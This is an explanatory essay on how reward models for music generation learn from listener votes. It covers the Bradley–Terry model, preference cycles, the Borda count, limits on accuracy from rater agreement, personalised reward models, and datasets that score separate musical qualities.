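Counting how often people contradict themselves is more informative than counting how many people do so at least once, because one slip in 30 comparisons can be enough to create a contradiction. In the original analysis of the synthetic sounds, *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data*, Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2017) report that 37 of the 46 listeners contradicted themselves at least once. The listeners had to say which sound better evoked human movement, a harder question than which they liked. Crispino and colleagues treat the contradictions as mistakes by listeners who each have a consistent ranking. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, agree that violations matter little if they come only from noisy decisions. Kattner and Gast (2022),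 in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, asked 145 people to compare every pair of 20 abstract paintings. The average person produced 39 cycles of three paintings (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), whereas random clicking would produce about 285. With faces, the average was 53.

The premise of a shared ranking is the most doubtful of the four. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual practice as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy readings of a common truth. In Kattner and Gast's data, the Bradley–Terry model fitted the pooled choices between paintings but not the pooled choices between faces. It did fit women's and men's choices between faces separately, though misfit is harder to detect in smaller groups, and the two groups ranked the faces slightly differently. A developer can reply that the score needn't describe any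 actual listener, because shipping one model to everybody requires some compromise and the average taste is an obvious candidate.

The remaining premise is that votes reveal the ranking. One vote doesn't record how strong a preference is, but the frequency of choices over many votes might. This works if disagreement is noise, because listeners choose less consistently when two clips are close in quality. But if one clip follows the prompt better, the other sounds cleaner, and 60% of listeners care most about the prompt while 40% care most about clean sound, a 60–40 vote measures the size of the two groups. The Bradley–Terry margin will then be only about 0.4, even if every listener has a strong preference.

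### Three listeners and a cycle

Suppose three clips for one prompt have these ratings:

| Clip | Acoustic quality | Text adherence | Musicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Three listeners rank clips A, B and C. The first cares only about acoustic quality and ranks them A-B-C, the second cares only about text adherence and ranks them B-C-A, and the third cares only about musicality and ranks them C-A-B. Each listener is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same three rankings to show that combining votes can create a cycle that no voter's ranking contains.

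Suppose two-thirds of listeners prefer clip A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle because it gives each clip a single score. Each clip wins one comparison and loses the other by the same margin, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. The average loss is 0.69, whereas predicting the true frequency of 67% would give 0.64. More votes from the same listeners won't close that gap. Equal scores also mean that the generator gets no extra reward for replacing B with A, although two-thirds of listeners would prefer the change.

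The same table can produce a cycle in one person's preferences. A listener who picks whichever clip is better on more qualities would choose A over B for acoustic quality and musicality, B over C for acoustic quality and text adherence, and C over A for text adherence and musicality. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* describes an experiment that gave 98 economics students choices designed to produce such a cycle, using health outcomes that differed in the risk of immediate death, further years of life and days of migraine. A listener who adds up the ratings with fixed weights can't have cyclic preferences. With equal weights, for instance, all three clips tie with a total of 6.

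### How often preferences are cyclic

Cycles are easy to construct but apparently rare in practice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) finds that about 6% of populations would have a cyclic majority if the six possible rankings of three outputs occurred in random proportions. Cycles seem to be rarer than that in real populations. Barbaro and Kurella, in *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found one cycle. Voters often share a left–right scale that makes cycles less likely, and listeners may not. But cycles were also rare in Kattner and Gast's pooled data, which contained two majority cycles among 1,140 triples of paintings and two among 1,140 triples of faces.

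*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence most directly relevant to generated media. Two panels of five professional designers ranked AI-made graphic designs, four for each prompt, on nine criteria such as typography and colour harmony. Depending on the criterion, the panel's majority preferences formed a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, compared with 21% for random rankings. The figure for an existing dataset of photo-style images was 6%. No individual designer's choices contained a cycle, but designers kept choosing until their ranking of the four was settled, which would encourage consistency. Some of the majority cycles are probably due to chance, because each pair received only five votes.

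Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking. They also conclude that the low cycle rates rule out factions with incompatible tastes, but this doesn't follow. If three designers hold one ranking and two hold another, the majority preference always matches the ranking of the three, so there are no cycles, however far apart the factions are. A cycle requires at least three different rankings in the right balance.

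Preferences that rarely form cycles may still not fit the Bradley–Terry model, which requires a stronger condition. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C at least 70% of the time. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues that found little evidence of true cycles but many violations of this stronger condition.

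Music datasets often can't show whether preferences form cycles, in which listeners prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* reports that cycles are relatively scarce, but recommends publishing an "intransitivity ratio" with any ranking built from paired choices. Calculating that ratio requires votes on all three pairs within some sets of three outputs. MusicRL's users heard only two clips per prompt, so their 300,000 votes could not have contained a cycle within a prompt.

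### The Borda count

When people do disagree, fitting one score to their choices settles the disagreement by a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who voted or which quality they were attending to. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to choices affected by hidden context ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average chance that an output beats the others.

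Training stops changing the scores only when each clip's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average chance of winning, so a clip with a higher actual average must have a higher score.

Suppose three listeners rank three clips A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A.

| Clip | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
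| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Clip A beats each rival head to head, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers B to C. The fitted scores imply that A beats B 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. The votes contain no cycle and break only the stronger condition, which requires A to beat C every time, as B does.

The result also depends on which clips people compared. Without C, clip A would come first. With a near-identical copy of C added, B's Borda count rises to 80% while A's stays at 60%. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk with generated outputs, because a model tends to produce many variants of the same thing. The winner can also change if the developer cleans the labels by collecting several votes on each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. The fitted scores then rank clips by how many comparisons they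 win by majority, which puts A first again.

Whether B should win depends on what the music is for. Two in five listeners like A least, while none ranks B below second. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly accepted outputs over divisive ones, and that critics accuse it of rewarding blandness. The developer adopts this rule without deliberately choosing it. It may suit listeners who want background music, but it is a poor rule for a musician looking for something distinctive.

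Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the single score ranks outputs by their average value to listeners if the hidden differences act like independent noise with the same spread for every output. Musical taste probably doesn't meet this condition, because a listener who hates hiss marks down every clip that has it. They prove that without some such condition, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from choices alone, even with unlimited votes.

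These results assume unlimited votes, randomly drawn pairs and a separate score for every output. A real reward model is trained on few votes and uses the same parameters to score every clip, so the Borda count shows the direction in which training moves the scores but only approximately where they end up.

### What one vote leaves out

In the workout example, the electronic track leads by 4 on text adherence, the piano piece leads by 3 on acoustic quality, and they tie on musicality. Apart from noise in the vote, a vote for the electronic track shows only that 4 × w₂ is greater than 3 × w₁. A listener with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.8, who doesn't care about hiss, would vote this way, and so would a listener with w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.4, who cares about hiss as much as about the prompt.

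An outsider can't work out the reasons for a vote by guessing. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) took 10,794 votes on creative and everyday prompts from LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. For each pair of responses, they had the language model GPT-4o write criteria that would favour each one. They sorted the criteria into two clusters by meaning, and the clusters had almost no relation to which criteria favoured the winning responses (0.001 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). Length, for instance, counted in favour of some responses and against others. The criteria were GPT-4o's guesses, so they don't show why people voted as they did, but they show that a plausible reason can be found for either outcome.

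Three kinds of extra data would help:

- **Votes on each quality.** In *Evaluation of Headrest-Integrated Loudspeakers for Enhanced Spatial Audio Immersion in Automotive Cabins* (2026), 19 listeners answered five preference questions about every pair, and the researchers correlated each person's answers about particular qualities with that person's overall choice. A listener who likes a clip may credit it with every virtue, which would inflate the correlations. The questions also have to concern the same pairs. Zhu and colleagues used different prompts for each criterion, so their data can't show how a designer traded typography against colour.
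- **Controlled pairs.** If two clips are identical except for the hiss, all other qualities cancel and the vote depends on w₁ alone. *Individual Listener Preference for Strength of Single-Microphone Noise-Reduction* separates two effects of noise reduction in this way, with some recordings that have only less noise and others that have only more distortion. Crispino and colleagues made most of their sounds by removing or flattening features of one original, such as its variation in pitch or volume. The method suits hiss better than musicality, which nobody knows how to change while leaving everything else alone.
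- **Stated reasons.** A user who picks a clip could also tick "less hiss" or "closer to my prompt". This is cheap, but people don't always know why they prefer something.

### Alternatives to one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each output a distribution of scores, whose width reflects how much hidden context matters. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

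P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, A wins 64% of the time. A second version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of score values. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is itself a special case of a more general model with probabilistic scores.

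To test the idea, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a chatbot dataset in which people judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They left out which criterion applied to each pair, then measured the share of the variation in scores that the outputs themselves account for. With the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness votes and 0.77 for the harmlessness votes, but 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected that information was missing. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of their categorical distributions reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This caution makes sense for dangerous advice, but in music it would penalise any clip that divides listeners, and so add to the blandness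 that critics see in the Borda count.

Score distributions don't solve the problem of cycles. In the bell-curve version, the clip with the higher mean is always the favourite, so the model can't represent a cycle. The categorical version allows weak cycles, but it treats the scores of two clips as independent, whereas one listener's taste affects both.

Another approach is to give the reward model the hidden context. Jia and colleagues trained reward models that take a stated criterion as input, along with the prompt and the responses. These models picked the response that the criterion favoured about 97% of the time, while the best ordinary reward model they tested predicted about 69% of the original votes. Applying the criterion is a much easier task than predicting the votes, because GPT-4o had written each criterion to favour one of the two responses. The result shows that a reward model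 can apply a stated preference.

A more radical option is a model that takes both outputs at once and predicts the winner directly. In the three-listener example, it can learn the 67% win rate for every pair. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, keep more structure by giving each item three scores, comparing items on each, and letting the majority of the three comparisons decide. This method can reproduce any set of win rates among three items. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits the data into a part that one ranking explains and a cyclic remainder, so a researcher can see how much a single score would miss.

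Without scores, though, training has no reward to maximise. Choosing the best of 16 clips could take 120 comparisons instead of 16 scores, and a cycle in the preferences may leave no winner. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that uses pairwise preferences and aims to produce a generator that no other generator beats on average. For the three-listener cycle, that generator would produce each clip a third of the time.

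There is still little evidence that ordinary votes require a model that can represent cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a pairwise model on artificial cycles, built by judging one pair on honesty, for example, and the next on helpfulness. The test shows that the model can represent cycles, but these cycles did not come from people's votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trains reward models for chatbots, accepts that preferences are partly cyclic and uses the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation. It also corrects or gives less weight to labels whose cycles contradict a trusted reward model. This removes mistakes, but it can also remove real differences in taste, and the cleaned data will then fit a single score better than people's actual preferences do.

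## How much listeners disagree, and what that limits

How well a single score can serve listeners depends on how often and why they disagree. The usual measure is rater agreement, the share of pairs on which two people, or two sets of labels, choose the same output. Two people clicking at random would agree half the time, so 50% means no agreement beyond chance.

### Measured agreement

Cideron and colleagues, who developed MusicRL, agreed with its users on 60% of the 156 pairs they checked. They contrast this with the 73–77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues estimated for text summaries in 2020, and take the low figure as a sign that judging music is inherently subjective. But agreement was close to that for text in CMI-Pref, a music dataset that Ma and colleagues published in 2026. Three annotators made a second set of judgements on all 500 of its test pairs and matched about 75% of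 the original labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) quotes a similar figure for text, 73% for chatbot answers to general instructions.

| Judgements compared | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MusicRL, team and users (156 pairs) | 60% | about 52–68% |
| CMI-Pref test pairs, musicality | 75.2% | 71.1–78.7% |
| CMI-Pref test pairs, text adherence | 75.0% | 70.9–78.5% |
| CMI-Pref pairs with several votes, musicality | 72.4% | – |
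| CMI-Pref pairs with several votes, text adherence | 69.1% | – |
| Text summaries (2020) | 73–77% | – |

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends publishing confidence intervals with agreement figures. MusicRL's figure, for example, comes from 156 pairs, which leaves a range of 16 points. The CMI-Pref test figures may also be slightly too high. Three people judged every pair, but the intervals are as wide as 500 comparisons would give, so Ma and colleagues may have first combined the three votes into a majority, which is more consistent than one person's vote. If the majority matches a single vote 75% of the time, two individuals could agree as little as 69% of the time, which is about the rate among the pairs with several votes.

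The choice of pairs probably explains much of the remaining gap between MusicRL and CMI-Pref. MusicRL's users compared two clips from one generator, whereas CMI-Pref draws on 23 models and commercial services, from early open models to recent versions of Suno. When the Bradley–Terry scores of two clips differ by 0.4, listeners split 60 to 40, and two of them agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. At a difference of 2, they split 88 to 12 and agree 79% of the time. The same people with the same tastes could therefore produce both agreement rates. However, MusicRL's users could skip a close pair, while CMI-Pref's annotators had to choose, which should have narrowed the gap.

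Agreement also depends on the instructions listeners receive. MusicRL's users received none, so one might favour a catchy tune and another the absence of hiss. CMI-Pref's annotators read the prompt before listening and judged text adherence and musicality separately. Their guide defined musicality as sounding "finished, natural, and professional" and listed good and bad signs, such as a steady or an unstable rhythm. Two people can agree that a track sounds professional even if only one of them would choose to play it, so some of CMI-Pref's higher agreement may come from asking a narrower question.

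The effect of expertise is less clear. Ma and colleagues describe their 31 annotators as experts but don't compare them with ordinary listeners. They suggest that people agree more about musicality than about text adherence because judging text adherence takes more musical knowledge, such as how to recognise a Baroque style. Agreement was slightly higher for musicality in the pairs with several votes, but almost the same for both in the test pairs.

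All this weakens the inference that people disagree more about music than about text. MusicRL's 60% agreement came from a test with close pairs, an open question and two different groups of people, any of which could lower agreement about text as well.

### Why agreement is not a ceiling

A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, though researchers often assume it can't. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed this in simulations. In one, two artificial annotators labelled items according to the same probabilities, and a simple model was trained on 1,000 of their labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.16, while the model's agreement with them was about 0.35. The model's agreement was higher because it always gave the more probable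 label, whereas each annotator sometimes gave the less probable one. It was also higher in many simulations where the annotators had different thresholds. It was lower when the model lacked information that strongly influenced the annotators, as a music reward model would if it couldn't detect what listeners respond to.

To calculate the range of possible accuracies, suppose that a share p of listeners would choose clip A from a given pair, and that each vote is an independent draw. The best predictor always predicts the majority's choice, so it is right with probability q, the larger of p and 1 − p. (*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) gives the equivalent result for errors, that the lowest possible error rate is the average of the smaller share.) Two listeners agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², since they can both choose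 the majority's clip or both choose the other.

Let m = 2q − 1 be the majority's lead, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. Then, for each pair:

best accuracy = (1 + m) / 2

agreement = (1 + m²) / 2

If the average agreement over all pairs is a, the average of m² must be 2a − 1. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the average of m is at most √(2a − 1), which gives the upper limit on accuracy. The lower limit for the best predictor is a, because using another listener's vote as the prediction would be right with probability a.

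a ≤ accuracy of the best predictor ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With MusicRL's agreement of 60%, the best possible accuracy is between 60% and 72%. It is 60% if listeners are unanimous on a fifth of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 72% if they split about 72 to 28 on every pair. For CMI-Pref's agreement of 75%, the range is 75% to 85%. Agreement alone can't narrow these ranges, but collecting many votes on each pair would, because it would show whether the split is similar from pair to pair.

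Ma and colleagues' reward model correctly predicted 78.2% of the musicality labels, more than the 75.2% agreement between the two sets of human labels. They concluded that this was not suspiciously high, and the calculation supports them, since a predictor could reach about 85% without overfitting.

MusicRL's reward model is harder to judge. If true agreement is 52%, the bottom of its interval, the best possible accuracy is between 52% and 60%, and the reward model has already reached the maximum. If true agreement is 68%, the best possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%, so better training could help a lot.

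The upper limit assumes that both voters come from the same population and vote independently. MusicRL compares its team with its users, who may agree with one another more than with the team. If so, a predictor of users' votes could exceed 72%. The lower limit still holds, because the team's choices predicted 60% of the users'. Votes are not independent if every rater hears the clips in the same order and favours the first, which raises agreement for a reason unrelated to the music.

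Estimating each pair's split directly from a few votes makes people look too predictable. If three listeners choose by tossing coins, the majority's share is either two-thirds or all of the votes, and averages 75%, even though the true split is even. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) studies the corresponding bias in labels of emotion. Average agreement between listeners avoids this bias and needs only two votes per pair, but it gives a range rather than a single figure.

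### Carelessness, near-ties and taste

The same agreement rate can have different causes. Plank (2022) objects in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* to treating variation in labels as noise, because some of it reflects real disagreement or questions with several plausible answers.

Some listeners are careless. CMI-Pref's annotators played each clip for a median of 13.5 seconds, though the median clip lasted 30. Ma and colleagues interpret this as people spending more time on harder pairs, which is plausible, but anyone who stops at 13 seconds will miss a dropout at 20. Random votes pull every split towards 50–50. If attentive listeners split 80 to 20 and a fifth of all votes are random, the recorded split is 74 to 26. The favourite stays the same, so a reward model can still learn the right order, but with smaller margins. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports the same pattern for text,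 where reward models' predicted probabilities moved closer to 50% as the researchers flipped more labels.

Some questions put to listeners have a right answer, such as whether a clip contains the requested saxophone. For these, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives an upper limit on raters' average accuracy from how often they agree. The limit is about the square root of the agreement rate, provided that one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. If raters agree 75% of the time, they are right at most about 87% of the time on average. The limit doesn't apply to questions of taste, which have no right answer.

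Even attentive listeners with identical tastes disagree when two clips are almost equally good. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates this kind of disagreement by drawing annotators' labels from the Bradley–Terry formula. Such disagreement does little harm, because nearly everyone would be about equally pleased with either clip. Differences in taste are more serious. If 60% of listeners firmly prefer one clip and 40% the other, a generator trained on the pooled votes will keep disappointing the same people.

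Listeners may disagree because some are careless, because some pairs are nearly tied, or because tastes differ. Votes from different people can't separate these causes, but asking each person to judge the same pairs again would help. Careless listeners would reverse some choices even on pairs where almost everyone else agrees. If near-ties were the cause, listeners would reverse their choices mostly on close pairs. If taste were the cause, they would repeat their own choices and keep disagreeing with others.

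The same formula shows how much personalisation could gain. Suppose two users agree 60% of the time. If each user also repeats their own choices only 60% of the time, there is no stable personal taste to learn, so knowing who is voting doesn't help. If each repeats 90% of their choices, the best predictor that knows the listener could be right 90% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 72% for one that doesn't. The second vote has to be independent of the first, so it should come after people have forgotten their answers. The published agreement figures for MusicRL and CMI-Pref don't include how often listeners repeat their own choices, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to taste.

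### Taste apart from musicality

*PAG-Agent* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that listeners' preferences can differ from their judgements of musicality. Its system tailors an album to one listener. A language model that can process audio writes a profile of the listener's taste from their favourite songs and personal details, such as age, occupation and cultural background. Another model turns the profile into instructions for an existing music generator. Fifty people rated albums made in three ways, without knowing that any had been customised. They separately rated musicality, which the researchers defined independently of personal taste, and their own preference, each from 1 to 5.

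| Method | Musicality | Personal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 4.30 | 3.68 |
| Songs and details in a single instruction | 4.42 | 4.12 |
| PAG-Agent | 4.40 | 4.76 |

Preference ratings rose by more than a point while musicality ratings hardly changed, even though listeners who like an album often rate it highly on everything. But the generic prompt contained no information about the listener, so some of the gain could come from more detailed instructions of any kind. An album tailored to another participant would be a better control. An automatic score for how closely an album matched a listener's profile had a correlation of 0.64 with preference and −0.16 with musicality, which is some evidence that the tailoring itself mattered.

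People also interpret the same request differently. In *One Prompt, Many Sounds*, Stylianou, Francombe and colleagues (2026) asked 11 listeners to adjust the tone of a recording until it matched a written request. Each listener did this by moving a cursor around a square. One axis traded bass against treble and the other traded the middle frequencies against both extremes, by up to 6 decibels either way. The 120 requests produced 1,320 settings.

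Stylianou and colleagues measured the spread by generalised variance, which combines the variation in both directions. It ranged from 2.19 to 250.60 across requests, equivalent to standard deviations of about 1.2 and 4 decibels if the spread were equal in each direction. Settings scattered evenly over the whole square would have a generalised variance of 144, so listeners seem to have moved towards opposite sides on the most divisive request, although with 11 people chance may have contributed. Averaging two such groups would give a setting that hardly anyone chose.

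The task was to match a phrase rather than to find the most pleasant sound, so the spread reflects differences in both taste and interpretation. A request such as "The sound is very rough" doesn't make clear what the person wants changed. A follow-up question could settle what the words mean, but differences in taste would remain.

Taste also varies between cultures, which MusicRL gives as one reason for using its users' votes. *MusicTwins* (Liessens Dujardin and Miao, 2026) reviews research linking responses to music with sociocultural background, age, expertise and familiarity, and notes that musical preference is generally only weakly linked to the main personality traits. Greenberg and colleagues (2022), cited by Mao and colleagues, studied listeners in 53 countries and reported both universals and variations in their reactions to Western music. Because the music was Western, the study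 can't show how those listeners would judge music from their own traditions.

These findings suggest that a reward model's scores probably depend on who voted, but they don't show how much. Country and age group are also only rough guides to one person's taste, so replacing one global score with a score for each country would still miss most of the differences between two neighbours.

### Personalised reward models

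A personalised reward model takes information about the listener as an extra input, so the same clip can score highly for one person and poorly for another. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one for chatbots. From a user's past choices and any stated wishes, the model writes a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria for the current request, then scores each answer against the list. It repeats this several times and averages the scores. For users who have given little feedback, it also finds people with similar inferred preferences and includes scores based on their choices in the average. The reported gains are modest given how much extra computation this takes. They average 2.31% over the best earlier personalised models, with about 3% more from the repeated scoring and the use of similar users' choices.

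The main obstacle is a lack of data. Suppose a listener prefers cleaner recordings, but the clips differ so much in other ways that the listener votes for the cleaner one only 60% of the time. After 21 votes, there is still a 17% chance that most went to the less clean clip. Learning several such preferences, and how they change between a workout and a dinner party, takes many more votes than most users will give.

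Other kinds of evidence can partly replace votes. Mao and colleagues use eight favourite songs and a personal profile. In a test on 25 people, their automatic match score was 0.60 with only the songs, 0.61 with only the profile and 0.74 with both. These scores overstate the value of the profile, because they compare the album with a description of taste that another model derived from the same songs and profile. Collecting this data also creates a privacy risk, and the researchers are withholding the raw data to reduce the chance that participants are identified.

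Liessens Dujardin and Miao use far more text per person, with up to 500 writings from each of 85 Reddit users. They trained a model to answer questions about music as a particular person would. In tests on ten people outside the training data, the training made the model's answers more faithful to the person. They name reward models as one possible use, but the recordings were classical, so the method's value for other music is unknown. They also distinguish preference from behaviour, because someone may play a piece repeatedly to study it. Play counts may therefore be a misleading substitute for votes.

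Without personalisation, training tends to favour the majority. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split, the model tuned with a weak KL penalty chose the electronic track over the piano piece 98% of the time. If the split came from taste, two listeners in five would nearly always get the track they like less. The voters also may not represent everyone who will use the generator. Ma and colleagues found that their reward model gave higher musicality scores to classical, jazz and pop than to electronic and experimental music. When a prompt leaves the genre open, a generator trained on these scores could get more reward by avoiding the lower-scoring genres.

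Personalisation reduces this risk only for listeners whose tastes the model can infer. Borrowing from similar users works poorly for someone with unusual taste, because there are few such users, and a user with no history will probably get something close to the average. An easier remedy is to let people state what they want. PAG-Agent does something similar by changing the generator's instructions instead of retraining it. But stating a preference helps only if a prompt can express it and the generator can still satisfy it after training on everyone's votes.

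## Separate scores for separate qualities

A developer who wants to know why listeners chose a clip can ask them to judge each quality separately. Several research groups have collected judgements this way and trained models to predict a score for each quality. Whether this is worth the extra work depends on how well people can judge the qualities independently, and on whether several scores predict choices better than one.

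### How the schemes divide a judgement

*Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (Tjandra, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores speech, music and other sound on four axes. Production quality covers technical matters such as clarity, and is close to acoustic quality. Production complexity is roughly the number of components in the audio. Content enjoyment covers emotional impact, artistic skill and the listener's own experience. Content usefulness is how likely someone is to reuse the clip in their own work.

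Two other schemes are for full songs. *SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers the overall impression a song leaves, including whether it is coherent and memorable. *SongBench* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead covers the elements of making a song, from the singing to the final mix. CMI-Pref, the dataset of Ma and colleagues, has only two questions: which clip is better as music, and which follows the prompt better.

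| Scheme | Qualities | Raters | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobox Aesthetics | Production quality, production complexity, enjoyment, usefulness | 158 screened raters, 3 per clip | 97,000 clips rated 1–10 |
| SongEval | Coherence, memorability, natural vocal phrasing, clear structure, musicality | 16 people with musical training, 4 per song | 2,399 songs rated 1–5 |
| SongBench | Vocals, instruments, melody, structure, arrangement, mixing, musicality | 10 experts, at least 3 per song | 11,717 songs rated 1–10 |
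| CMI-Pref | Musicality, adherence to the prompt | 31 annotators, usually 1 per pair | 4,027 pairs compared |

Tjandra and colleagues accepted raters whose scores for production quality and complexity closely matched those of experts, but did not require a match on enjoyment. Wu and colleagues started with 29 candidates and dropped those who ranked the music generators in the wrong order. From the rest, they kept the ten who agreed best with four senior experts and separated the generators most clearly. Selecting raters this way makes the ratings consistent, but it also removes people who might have had good reasons to disagree. It may also make scores on different axes more correlated, because a rater chosen for telling good generators from bad ones may give the good ones higher scores on every axis.

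The lists also omit different qualities. SongEval has no axis for acoustic quality, so a rater who dislikes an audible hiss must either ignore it or lower another score, probably musicality. *Song Aesthetics Evaluation with Multi-Stem Attention and Hierarchical Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) describes a private dataset of 1,569 Chinese songs rated on acoustic quality, singing, melody, arrangement and overall quality, but not on structure.

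*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents 918,315 human choices about images, covering aesthetics, text adherence, quality of detail and the image overall. Its model, MPS (Multi-dimensional Preference Score), takes the quality to be judged as an extra input, so one network can give the same image four different scores. Because people also made an overall choice, researchers can measure how their separate judgements relate to it. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the judgement into about sixty yes-or-no questions for images and a similar number for videos.

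### Can people judge the qualities separately?

Ratings of two qualities can be correlated for several reasons. The qualities themselves may go together, since a better generator tends to be better at most things. Their definitions may overlap, as those of "coherence" and "clear structure" do. Or a listener's overall impression may influence every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect. A high correlation alone doesn't show which of these explains it.

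Tjandra and colleagues report that their four axes are usually not strongly correlated, but in music, enjoyment, usefulness and production quality seem to overlap a good deal. Ten trained annotators rated 500 music clips that other people had already rated for overall quality. The overall ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the annotators' ratings of enjoyment, 0.80 with usefulness and 0.78 with production quality. Because enjoyment and usefulness both correlate so strongly with overall quality, they must also correlate with each other, at 0.37 or higher. The automatic predictor of usefulness also matched the annotators' ratings of production quality slightly better than their ratings of usefulness (0.59 against 0.56).

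Production complexity is the exception, correlating at only 0.49 with overall quality. This makes sense because raters can count a recording's components without deciding whether it is good. For the same reason, complexity is a weak guide to preference. When Kim and colleagues used Audiobox's predicted complexity to pick winners in 1,560 pairs from AIME, a dataset of crowdsourced comparisons, they were right exactly half the time.

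SongEval's axes look even less distinct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the axes may overlap and that raters find them hard to separate, but publish no correlations between them. Their comparison with Audiobox's automatic scores gives an indirect test. If the raters had judged five different things, predicted production quality should have correlated more strongly with some than with others, but its correlations with all five were between 0.60 and 0.64. Correlations with a measure of vocal range varied slightly more, from 0.66 for coherence to 0.75 for musicality. Kim and colleagues also tested the model trained on SongEval's ratings, which predicts each axis separately. On the AIME pairs, its five scores predicted the winner between 64.2% and 65.3% of the time, so they were nearly interchangeable for this purpose.

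The songs themselves may explain some of the overlap. SongEval includes a few deliberately poor examples, such as incomplete and off-pitch songs. A song that breaks down halfway deserves low marks for coherence, structure and musicality.

Wu and colleagues criticise SongEval for this overlap and argue that narrower definitions keep the qualities apart. They don't report correlations between their own axes either. In their published averages for 11 generators, melody and mixing have a correlation of 0.98, so either axis would rank the generators in almost the same order. This doesn't prove that raters confused melody with mixing, because the averages mostly reflect real differences between weak and strong generators.

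CMI-Pref gives the clearest evidence of how one person answers separate questions. Annotators were warned in the guide that a clip could win on adherence and lose on musicality, but they still chose the same clip for both in 3,309 of 4,027 votes (82%). Unrelated answers would have matched about half the time. One person's answers to the two questions also matched more often than two people's answers to the same question, which agreed on only about 70% of the pairs with several votes. Either a halo effect or stable differences in taste that affect both answers would produce this pattern.

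Annotators were less confident in both answers when they chose different clips for musicality and adherence, which suggests that many of the 718 split votes were close calls. Pairs judged by two people could show how much the two questions differ. If one annotator's choice on musicality predicts a second annotator's choice on musicality no better than it predicts the second annotator's choice on adherence, the questions measure much the same thing. Ma and colleagues don't report this comparison.

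The most direct test is to damage one quality and see whether the ratings of the others stay the same. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026) includes songs of this kind in its test set, such as ones that are memorable but incoherent. The organisers use them to test automatic predictors, but the songs could also test human raters.

### CMI-RM: two scores from one network

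Ma and colleagues trained a reward model, CMI-RM, to give one score for musicality and another for adherence. Many music generators now accept lyrics and a reference recording as well as a text description, so CMI-RM accepts them too. It scores a clip in four steps:

1. Existing networks turn the text, the lyrics, the reference recording and the clip into vectors. If a user supplied no lyrics or recording, zeros take their place.
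2. A small transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, combines the parts of the prompt.
3. Another transformer layer processes the prompt and the clip together, so that its description of each moment in the clip can depend on what the user asked for.
4. The model condenses this description over time, and a final small network turns it into the two scores.

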